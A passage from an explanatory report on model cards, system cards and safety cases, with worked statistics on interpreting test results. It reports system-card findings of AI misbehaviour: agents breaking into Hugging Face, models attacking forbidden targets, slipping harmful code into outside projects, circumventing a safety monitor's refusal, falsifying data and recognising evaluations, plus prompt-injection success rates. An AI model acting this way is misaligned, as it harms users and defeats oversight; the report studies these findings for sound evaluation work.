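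In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models out of 100 points. A program searched the web for information on each topic, and three language models then voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Several leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored around 80%, while most providers fell below 60%.

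The scores by topic are more useful to a regulator than a provider's total, which can hide a serious gap. Safety evaluation and critical risks together account for 45 points, so a provider could publish nothing on either and still score 55. Deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety each carried four points per model, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each topic. They lost 148 (74%) on deceptive behaviour, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety.

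The exact scores warrant caution. The paper describes 23 scored topics, but its table lists 36. A vote of "absent" may mean only that the search missed a document, and "detailed" means that a passage was specific, whether or not anyone had checked it. The program searched technical reports and blog posts as well as cards, so the scores describe everything a developer has published, not just the card.

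In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements for what model cards should contain, based on 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks and three earlier studies of model cards. They then checked ten real cards against these requirements. Five came from 22 cards that the earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

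All ten cards gave information on the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the five trending ones did. Few cards described measures for security, safety or privacy, and none explained which factors influenced the model's accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues had given factors their own section, and without it a reader can't tell which groups or conditions a developer should have tested. Overall, Puhlfürß and colleagues found that developers wrote mainly about capability and reliability and neglected fairness, explainability and the user's autonomy.

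Ten cards are too few to estimate how common any gap is. But these gaps appeared even though half the cards came from a pool of praised examples, which should have made practice look better than it is.

Neither study settles how much a card should say. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*. They collected 240 popular projects from Hugging Face, GitHub and Kaggle, all active in the year before July 2025. From these and from existing frameworks, they extracted 217 items that documentation might include and grouped them into eight modules. One person did the coding and later rechecked a small sample. Each item has a weight, and each module has a baseline for how much is enough.

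The weakness of this approach is that its weights and baselines come largely from how often popular projects already report each item. An item that developers usually omit would start with a low weight, even if a regulator needed it to reach a decision. Yang and colleagues let different readers set their own priorities, which could correct this, but readers would then have to derive the standard from their own task. The published weights and baselines are better suited to helping a developer check whether its card is unusually thin.

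### What outside reviewers thought of the documents

Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), studied whether readers could use what developers wrote, which counting topics can't show. Their participants were 19 people who work on AI policy from outside the industry, 13 from civil-society groups and six from law and regulation. Each took part in a 60-minute online session between July and October 2023. Participants first described the questions that an ideal document would answer, then read a completed example of a real one while thinking aloud, and finally discussed solutions to a scenario. The examples included Google's model cards and data cards, Meta's system cards and two kinds of document from Microsoft.

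The participants thought such documents were valuable, but Kawakami and colleagues identified four barriers in the participants' comments. Companies treated end users of AI systems as a secondary concern, and tended to showcase models that reflected well on them instead of those with high risks. They also relied too heavily on transparency to bring about change, and passed the duty of responsible use on to users.

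None of these barriers is about the length of the documents. The second concerns which models a company documents, and a more detailed table in one model's card would not help readers assess a riskier model that has no card. The third resembles Ananny and Crawford's objection that people may see a system and still have no means of governing it. More detail could make the fourth barrier worse. A long list of out-of-scope uses helps a company choosing a model, but it also lets the developer blame that company or its customers when something goes wrong.

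The study can't show how common these views are. Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States, and the researchers sought out people already involved in AI policy, some of whom then suggested others. Kawakami and colleagues heard no new themes by the end, which suggests that they had covered only this group's range of opinion. No one performed a real review, so the sessions could not test whether a more detailed card would have led to a better decision. The documents also dated from 2023 or earlier. Kawakami did the work at Microsoft, where Chouldechova was also a researcher, though the findings do not reflect well on the industry.

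### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

A model card from November 2026 shows how a developer can use the format to report an unwelcome result. OpenAI's announcement *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November, introduced a model that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms can already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have verified, but this misses images that nobody has identified before. The new classifier gives each image a score, which helps human reviewers decide what to look at first. OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations.

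Child safety had been an exception to the spread of model cards. François, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) that fewer than five commercial classifiers existed for new abuse images and that their makers published little about how well they worked. Buyers often could not tell whether a product had been trained on real abuse images or combined a nudity detector with an estimate of age. The second method can miss abuse when the child's face is not visible. François and colleagues wrote that without such information, safety teams set thresholds wrongly, put human reviewers in the wrong places or gave up on the tools.

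OpenAI's card answers several of their questions. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) found that it covers the model's architecture, intended use and categories, with basic information about the data. The card also explains in some detail how catching more abusive images means raising more false alarms. OpenAI trained and tested the model on real images from past cases, in partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives reports of such material. Margaret Mitchell is an author of both articles and has an obvious interest in the format's success, but the importance of the card's main figure does not depend on her support.

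The classifier detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. A platform that knows this can lower the score at which it sends images to human reviewers, or add other safeguards. A regulator can ask OpenAI to explain the difference and set a date for a new test.

Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI found the classifier would send 48% fewer images to reviewers than its existing system while finding about the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the first result. If the old system flags 1,000 images and the new one flags 520 with the same number of abusive images among them, the abusive share rises by a factor of 1.92.

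In a further test on images from live services, reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. That figure helps OpenAI plan its staffing, but another platform could not simply adopt it, because the share of correct flags depends on how common abusive images are. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. On a service where one upload in 1,000 is abusive, a million uploads produce 850 correct flags and 999 false ones, so 46% are correct. Where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, they produce 85 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8% are correct. To estimate its workload, a platform needs separate flag rates for abusive and harmless images.

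Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card but said much work remained. OpenAI still has to investigate the cause of the racial gap and show that it is shrinking. The card uses US racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance, although Mitchell and her co-authors had asked in April for error rates by skin tone. Performance across age groups also needs to improve. The makers of other classifiers publish no cards, so a buyer can't tell whether OpenAI's detection rate for Black children is better or worse than theirs. For now, critics can hold only OpenAI, which disclosed the problem, to a figure, and this may discourage other developers from publishing cards.

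Ordinary auditors can't download the test images and repeat the test, as they could with the smile detector, because possessing these images is a crime in most countries. A more detailed card would not change this. Any independent check of the 61.3% would have to take place under the control of an organisation legally authorised to hold the images.

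## System cards as long accounts of a whole product

OpenAI's child-safety classifier is one model with one job, so a short card can describe most of it. A chatbot or coding agent takes more explaining because it may use several models, and the developer combines them with filters, tools and standing instructions (the system prompt). Developers write system cards to cover all of this, but many of the test results in them are for a model on its own, so readers have to work out what those results mean for the product.

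### From a model to a product

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example. The Prompt Index's *GPT-5 System Card Unpacked* describes it as a unified system that combines a fast model for everyday questions with one that reasons for longer. A router chooses between them, based partly on how hard the question seems. OpenAI describes this arrangement in the system card, but most of the card's evaluations test the two main models separately.

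To calculate how often the whole product answers unsafely, a regulator would need each model's results, how the router divides questions between the models, and how much the filter catches. Suppose the fast model answers 2% of risky questions unsafely and the reasoning model 0.5%. If the router sends 80% of risky questions to the fast model, the product's rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%. If it sends only 20% there, the rate is 0.8%. OpenAI could therefore roughly halve or double the product's rate without changing either model. A filter that stopped nine out of ten unsafe answers would reduce 1.7% to 0.17%.

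Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also passes some requests to other models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and that Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Someone who asks Fable about a virus may therefore receive an answer from Opus 5, and would have to look up that model's test results. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards.

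Standing instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which models use email, web browsers and other workplace software under ambiguous instructions that make mistakes likely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user for approval. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

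| Harmful outcome | Sol without the policy | Sol with it | Astra without the policy | Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. A downstream provider that builds Sol into its own product and writes its own instructions can't count on that reduction. For Astra, the policy made much less difference, and data leaks were slightly more common with the policy than without it. That small increase could easily be chance, but readers can't check because the table doesn't give the number of runs.

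*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the parts around it, including the servers that run it, the caches that store earlier answers, the connections to a company's data, and the access controls. If an assistant that searches a company's files before answering reveals one employee's salary to another, the cause may be a badly set permission or an old answer left in a cache. The model's test results would not show an investigator either problem.

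The proposed remedy is a machine-readable "Hazard-Aware System Card". It would list the system's components and their versions, the known hazards, the safeguard against each hazard, and the problems already fixed. Software would produce much of the card each time the developer built a new version, and a company could automatically block a release if a hazard had no recorded safeguard.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues' proposal does not fully answer their own criticism, because it makes the hosting platform and the software that runs the model optional items so that companies need not reveal sensitive intellectual property. They support the word "most" with examples rather than a count. They also work for Red Hat, which sells software for running systems of this kind. But the salary example does not depend on how common the omission is, because any investigator would need to know about the cache.

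OpenAI's Astra card covers more of the surrounding product than this criticism suggests. It describes encrypted storage for the model and a monitoring system that alerts staff, who can then stop the model's work. But OpenAI ran many of the safety tests with the safeguards off, which is reasonable because a filter can hide a weakness in the model that will matter if the filter fails. OpenAI notes that the results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests, measure only one layer of protection. A regulator approving the product needs results for the model both with and without its safeguards.

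### Three developers' cards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google documented their products differently in the system cards they released in the months before November 2026. All three companies released newer models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic writes the longest system cards. Its cards had passed 200 pages by February 2026, and the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published that June, has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The Astra card is a web page of nearly 250,000 characters (roughly 40,000 words). Google's cards are much shorter. Its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages.

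Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, opens with an executive summary arranged by type of risk. It includes unwelcome results, such as the finding that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agentic tests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August 2026 for its overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of that report, so someone checking the conclusion needs a second document, which has passages missing.

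OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven points about safety, then covers training, internal use, robustness, health, false statements, alignment and monitoring. It also keeps a change log, which had six entries by the end of the first month. OpenAI had corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, removed a chart it thought was confusing, and added appendices on two more models and a line of always-on agents. A customer who read the card in its first week saw different health scores from one who read it in October, so an auditor who cites the card should give the date of the version. The weakest part is the section on data and training, which has three short paragraphs and names no dataset.

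Google spreads the information over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for data processing, hardware and software. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash for known limitations, acceptable uses, safety policies and the approach to evaluation. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind assessed the most severe risks in a separate report.

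Publishing one detailed safety report per model family avoids repetition, but readers have to trust that nothing relevant changed from one model to the next. In 2025 Google said it would publish its fuller safety reports this way, Fortune reported. A governance specialist replied that versions adapted for a purpose such as coding can behave very differently from the model they came from.

The names "system card" and "model card" also remain unreliable. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls the document a model card, although the product can run as a single agent or as several working together.

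System cards can be compared on how they report prompt injection tests. In the executive summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives no rate, only that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every such test in the card. It published rates for the smaller Haiku 5.5. OpenAI reports its own test of Astra and another by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan also publishes results for many developers' models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, published by UA.News, summarises these results.

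| Model and test | Rate of successful attacks | What the rate counts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | 0.21% | Average per query | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's test for OpenAI | 8.5% | A success within 15 attempts | On |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's published figure | 7.1% | A success within 15 attempts | Off |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan's public results | 2.3% | A success across 15 attacks | Not stated |

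The two figures for Astra come from the same section of the same card, and one is 40 times the other. The number of attempts explains part of the gap. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. The rest presumably comes from the choice of attacks, since Gray Swan used 1,810 it had selected from its own attack competitions. A buyer who saw only the 0.21% figure would greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

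Readers can't use the table to rank the three developers. Haiku without safeguards has a lower rate than Astra with them, but this may only mean that Haiku faced easier attacks. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes the same problem with tests of ability, because developers who report the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

Gray Swan's public results solve much of this problem because one organisation tests all the models. Gray Swan has business ties to some of the developers, having tested Astra with OpenAI and developed new safety tests with Nvidia. According to UA.News, Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and controls their conclusions.

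### What a reader needs to know about a test

The gap between 0.21% and 8.5% shows how little a percentage means without a description of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for describing tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, along with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to judge one. The same questions apply to most safety tests.

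A reader first needs to know what the tasks were. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test to see whether Astra would do something similar. It gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The test covered only two planted targets, and OpenAI notes that it is limited evidence about other tasks.

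The wording of the prompt can change a result substantially. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be open by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into an outside software project, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Either figure would mislead a reader who didn't know the instructions.

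Scoring rules also matter, and the Astra card reports one well. HealthBench Professional is a test of medical answers that can reward a model for writing at length, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. It publishes the original score, the average length and the adjusted score. Astra's original score was 68.2 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters. The deduction is 1,185 ÷ 500 × 1.47 = 3.5 points, which gives the published 64.7. This small amount of extra detail, two numbers per model, lets anyone check the adjustment.

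Many results also need a human baseline, which shows how well people do on the same task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card, describes a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. Both figures are opinions about what would have happened, and a measured baseline would require a second group to do the same task without the model. Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have made it classify the model as more dangerous, since a score is hard to interpret without a threshold.

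Finally, the reader needs the number of trials and the resulting uncertainty. Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 96%. In Apollo Research's tests for the Astra card, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The interval for Sol is about 27% to 46%, so the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

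*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against the STREAM criteria. Each included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on examples of test questions and the exact conditions the model had worked under. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to report unprompted, not how well they follow STREAM. A few reviewers may have received some of the missing details privately, because several developers share more about their tests with government institutes.

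### What "no failures" means

The number of trials matters most when a developer reports no failures. If a model has a true failure rate of p and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
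|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

After 20 trials without a failure, the model could still fail in up to about one case in seven. After 300, the upper limit is about one in 100. A reader can estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of trials. If a regulator requires a failure rate below 5%, 20 trials without a failure are too few and 59 are just enough. If a card reports only "no failures", the regulator can't tell whether enough trials were run.

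The Astra card reports how OpenAI's models behaved after a second model, which checks commands for safety, refused an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The accompanying text doesn't give the number of runs, so readers have to estimate a minimum from another result. OpenAI reports that Sol exploited gaps in the checking system in 0.3% of cases. A rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 runs, because one case in 285 would round to 0.4%. If Astra had as many runs as Sol, its true failure rate in this test could be as high as about 1%.

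The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Anthropic's second prompt-injection test of Haiku 5.5 had 54 scenarios with 200 runs each. If all 10,800 runs had been clean, the upper bound would have been about 0.03% for those 54 scenarios. But if a model behaves much the same way on every run of a scenario, there are effectively only 54 independent trials, and the bound for new scenarios is about 5.4%. A card should therefore give both numbers.

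A test that finds no failures is evidence only about the conditions tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. That puts an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification under those conditions. Without the explanation, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, more than ten times that bound.

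The scoring may also miss failures. OpenAI had Astra redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks, and a monitoring model found no behaviour at the highest level of severity. The formula gives an upper limit of about one in 18,000 on the rate of severe behaviour that the monitor would flag. If the monitor recognised only half of the severe cases, the limit for all severe behaviour would be about one in 9,000.

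Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and running more trials cannot correct for this. In Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days for its work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Audit Cards, a proposed format for describing outside evaluations, would include conditions like these. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

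### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic attempt to score what developers disclose rates companies rather than individual system cards. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) divided transparency into three domains: the data, labour and computing power used to build a model; the model itself; and its distribution and use. Each domain had between 32 and 35 indicators, which are specific questions a scorer can answer, such as whether the developer discloses the model's size. A company's score out of 100 combines the answers.

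*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, found an average score of 40.69, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, which suggests that they want to avoid a low score but see little advantage in a high one.

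The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, so the fall in the average from 58 does not mean that every company became more secretive. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked closely with the scorers also did considerably better, so a high score partly reflects effort spent on the index.

The index is more useful to a reviewer for finding missing subjects than for judging the detail on those a company covers. On a yes-or-no indicator for safety results, "no failures" could earn the same point as "no failures in 300 trials". STREAM would distinguish between them, but only for a narrow class of tests.

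### Too long and too thin

Readers complain that system cards are too long to read and that they contain too little, sometimes in the same review. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's card for an earlier model and found it "stingy", but called Anthropic's longer cards "giant doorstops".

At 250 words a minute, the Astra card takes about two hours and 40 minutes to read, so an official who has to screen 20 products could spend more than a week reading cards of that size. A long card can also make a bad result hard to notice among trivial ones, whether or not the developer intends it.

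A good overview reduces this burden, and OpenAI publishes the seven opening points of the Astra card as a separate page. But readers who stop there miss important findings. In the overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It leaves out the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, in which Astra took malicious actions outside its scope in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. Astra could be an improvement on Sol and still do this, so a company about to give Astra access to its software would want to know both findings.

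For anyone who has to approve a system or check a claim, a card with too little detail is a more serious problem than one that is too long. A reader with enough time can search a long card, but can't recover a number that the developer left out. Long cards can also omit such numbers. Mowshowitz read the long card for Mythos 5.2 and still couldn't tell what result would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for biological risk.

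The information that would help most takes up little space. The number of scenarios and runs, the exact model version, and whether the safeguards were on would fit in three or four extra columns beside each result. The instructions given to the model and a few sample tasks need more room and could go in an appendix. Some of this is sensitive, since a full set of prompt-injection attacks would help attackers, and published test questions may end up in later models' training data. A developer can withhold such material and still state how many attacks it used and how often they worked.

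## Safety cases, from the main claim down to the evidence

In a safety case, the developer first states that the product is safe enough and must then show how the evidence supports that claim. A system card, by contrast, can list hundreds of test results and leave readers to reach their own conclusion about safety. A safety case also arranges the detail from the most general statement down to the raw records, so readers can trace the main claim to its evidence.

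### The parts of the argument

The main claim is the conclusion at the top of the safety case. The developer adds context that defines the claim's terms and states where it applies, including the system version and its intended users. The developer then gives the argument, a short explanation of why several narrower subclaims, if all true, would together establish the main claim. The developer can divide each subclaim in the same way, continuing until a piece of evidence, such as a test report or a log, supports a claim directly.

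Engineers usually draw the result as a tree, in either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or claims-arguments-evidence (CAE).

| Part | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim and subclaims | Goals, drawn as rectangles | Claims |
| Context | A rounded box attached to a goal | Part of the claim's wording, or a note |
| Argument | A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram | An argument |
| Evidence | A solution, drawn as a circle | Evidence |

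The choice of notation seldom matters to a reviewer, but each has a useful feature. CAE normally puts an argument between a claim and its support, so the writer has to explain every step. GSN lets the writer skip that explanation, but it has a small diamond, which model cards lack, to mark a claim as undeveloped. The diamond shows readers where the case is unfinished, though a careless or dishonest writer can leave out the diamond or the whole branch.

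Claims in a safety case become narrower and more precise further down the tree. The main claim covers the whole system and may contain no numbers, while a claim near the bottom may cover one test and give exact counts. The depth of a branch depends on where it ends. If it ends with a manager's opinion, readers can't trace its claims to the raw evidence, however many levels it has.

### A triage assistant

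Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to walk-in clinics. It questions patients as they arrive, then either refers them to a doctor or sends them home with advice. The company's main claim is that the assistant does not send urgent patients home more often than nurses do.

The context limits this claim to version 3 of the assistant and to adults at 12 named clinics. A patient counts as urgent if a panel of doctors, after reviewing the full medical record, judges that the patient needed treatment within 24 hours. The assistant is compared with the clinics' own nurses working normal shifts. These definitions stop the company from comparing its assistant with exhausted trainees or counting only the most obvious emergencies as urgent.

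Four subclaims support the main claim:

1. In a test at three of the clinics, the assistant sent home no larger a share of urgent patients than the nurses did.
2. The patients in the test resemble the patients at all 12 clinics.
3. The clinics will run the version that the company tested, with the same settings.
4. The clinics will notice quickly if the assistant gets worse, and will stop using it.

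The argument is that a test result applies to other clinics if their patients and system are similar to those in the test, and that it continues to hold if someone watches for changes. Each subclaim needs its own support. Under subclaim 1, the company makes three narrower claims and gives evidence for each.

| Claim under subclaim 1 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The doctors identified the urgent patients correctly | The panel's instructions and forms, and how often two doctors agreed about the same patient |
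| The comparison was fair | The test plan, and logs showing that the nurses and the assistant had the same information and did not see each other's decisions |
| The assistant sent home no more urgent patients than the nurses | A file with one line per patient, giving both decisions |

In the test, the nurses made all the real decisions and the company recorded what the assistant would have done. Of 2,000 urgent patients, the nurses sent home 80 (4%) and the assistant would have sent home 50 (2.5%). Thirty patients were in both groups, leaving 50 whom only the nurses got wrong and 20 whom only the assistant got wrong. The assistant's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.3), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

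### What the regulator reads and what the auditor samples

A regulator can start with the top two levels, which contain the main claim and its context, the argument, and the four subclaims. These fit on a page and are enough to judge whether the company has chosen the right claim and whether the subclaims would establish it.

The triage company's claim has a serious weakness that the regulator can find on that page. An assistant that referred every patient to a doctor would satisfy the main claim, because it would never send an urgent patient home, but it would also fill waiting rooms with people who have colds. Reading all 2,000 lines of the test file would not reveal this problem, because the file covers only urgent patients. The regulator should therefore ask for a second claim, about patients who are not urgent.

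The regulator may also notice a missing subclaim. If receptionists can overrule the assistant, the result depends on how they treat its advice, and none of the four subclaims covers that.

An auditor instead chooses one branch and follows it down to the evidence. Suppose the auditor picks the file of decisions. The assistant did better than the nurses by 30 patients, so the advantage would disappear if 30 of the file's 2,000 lines (1.5%) wrongly listed a patient as referred to a doctor when the assistant would have sent them home. To check a line, the auditor could rerun version 3 on the patient's recorded answers and compare its decision with the one in the file.

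The estimate for failure-free trials, three divided by the number of trials, applies here too. To rule out an error rate above 1.5%, the auditor needs to check about 200 randomly chosen lines and find no errors. If the auditor checked only 20 lines and found them all correct, the file could still contain as many as 278 wrong lines.

Checking one branch gives no assurance about the others. The auditor should choose the branch, and only after the company has finished the case, so that the company can't prepare one branch well and neglect the rest. A sensible choice is a branch where an error would overturn the main claim and the evidence looks weakest.

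### When to stop dividing a claim

A writer can stop dividing a claim when a competent reviewer could check it directly against evidence. A reviewer could nearly settle subclaim 3, about the version and settings, from the clinics' installation records. Subclaim 2 needs further division because the test patients could resemble the clinics' patients in age, language, symptoms or time of arrival. The company should make a separate claim about each of these and compare the test patients with the clinics' records.

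A branch can also safely end where an error could not change the decision. For example, a safety case doesn't need a branch about birthdays just because the test file gives the wrong one for a patient of 50. A certificate from another body can also end a branch, provided someone checks that it covers this version of the system and this use.

Dividing a claim further than this makes the safety case take longer to read and adds a step to the argument with every division. Each added step may be wrong even if all the claims below it are true.

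### How a general claim hides doubt

Suppose the triage company is 95% confident in each of the four subclaims its argument needs. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the doubts are related, the chance is at least 80%, because four 5% risks add up to at most 20%. It reaches 95% only if the subclaims are either all true or all false.

The main claim is stated without a number, so someone who reads only that claim can't see that a fifth of the confidence has been lost. The loss grows with the number of subclaims.

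| Subclaims that the argument needs | Each held at 95%, independent | Each held at 95%, worst case | Each held at 99%, independent | Each held at 99%, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 82% | 80% |

This can change a decision. With the costs in the X-ray example, the regulator would approve a system only if its chance of failing was at most one in six (about 17%). If the triage regulator has the same costs and treats the remaining doubt as the chance that the main claim is false, it should refuse a system whose four subclaims each have 95% confidence, because that chance is 19%. At 96% each, the chance falls to 15% and the regulator should approve. These figures assume that the argument is sound. If the regulator is only 95% sure of that, its confidence in the main claim with subclaims at 95% drops from 81% to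 77%.

The calculation depends on the 95%, which someone had to estimate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) studied how to produce such estimates, using an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They found that putting numbers on confidence was challenging, but that trying to do so could improve the safety case. That is plausible, because someone choosing between 90% and 99% for subclaim 2 has to think about how the test patients might differ from the rest.

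To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues also propose a Delphi exercise in which language models replace all the experts. In a Delphi exercise, experts estimate something separately, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Here, the models estimate confidence in the claims at the bottom of the tree. Another team could repeat the exercise and read the models' reasoning. But similar models may share the same mistake, and repeating the exercise would then only reproduce it.

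Another proposal helps developers decide which defeaters to investigate first. A defeater is a reason a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, such as a clinic's patients being much older than those in the test. Prioritizing defeaters is probably more useful to a regulator than a single percentage, because it gives the regulator something specific to ask about.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, however, reports little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when safety practitioners used it. People who propose a technique usually show one example with a plausible-looking answer and do not test the technique in a controlled experiment or against past cases. A regulator should therefore not use 81% as a pass mark. The calculation is more useful as a warning that several nearly certain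 subclaims can leave considerable doubt about the main claim, and as a reason to ask which subclaim is weakest.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as an independent adviser. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes of the loss, and *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the safety case as well as the aircraft.

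*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. In a later conference speech, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Piper 25*, he recalled that the outsourced work had produced a large amount of paper, which concluded that the aircraft was safe.

The failure most relevant to a reviewer came in 2004, when BAE Systems handed over its work. Its analysts had left many hazards "Open" or "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation of further work. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. This falsely reassured the ministry's team and QinetiQ.

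The top of the tree looked finished, but many branches below it had no evidence. A regulator who reads only the top two levels could also mistake the case for a finished one. A simple safeguard is to put the number of undeveloped claims beside the main claim and list them. "The assistant is as safe as nurses, with 9 of 40 supporting claims still open" would lead to a different discussion than the same sentence without the count.

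In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults he had found in military safety cases, including bureaucratic length, obscure language, audits that covered only process, a prior assumption that the system was safe, and too little say for the people who operated the aircraft. His review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and set out six principles: they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009.

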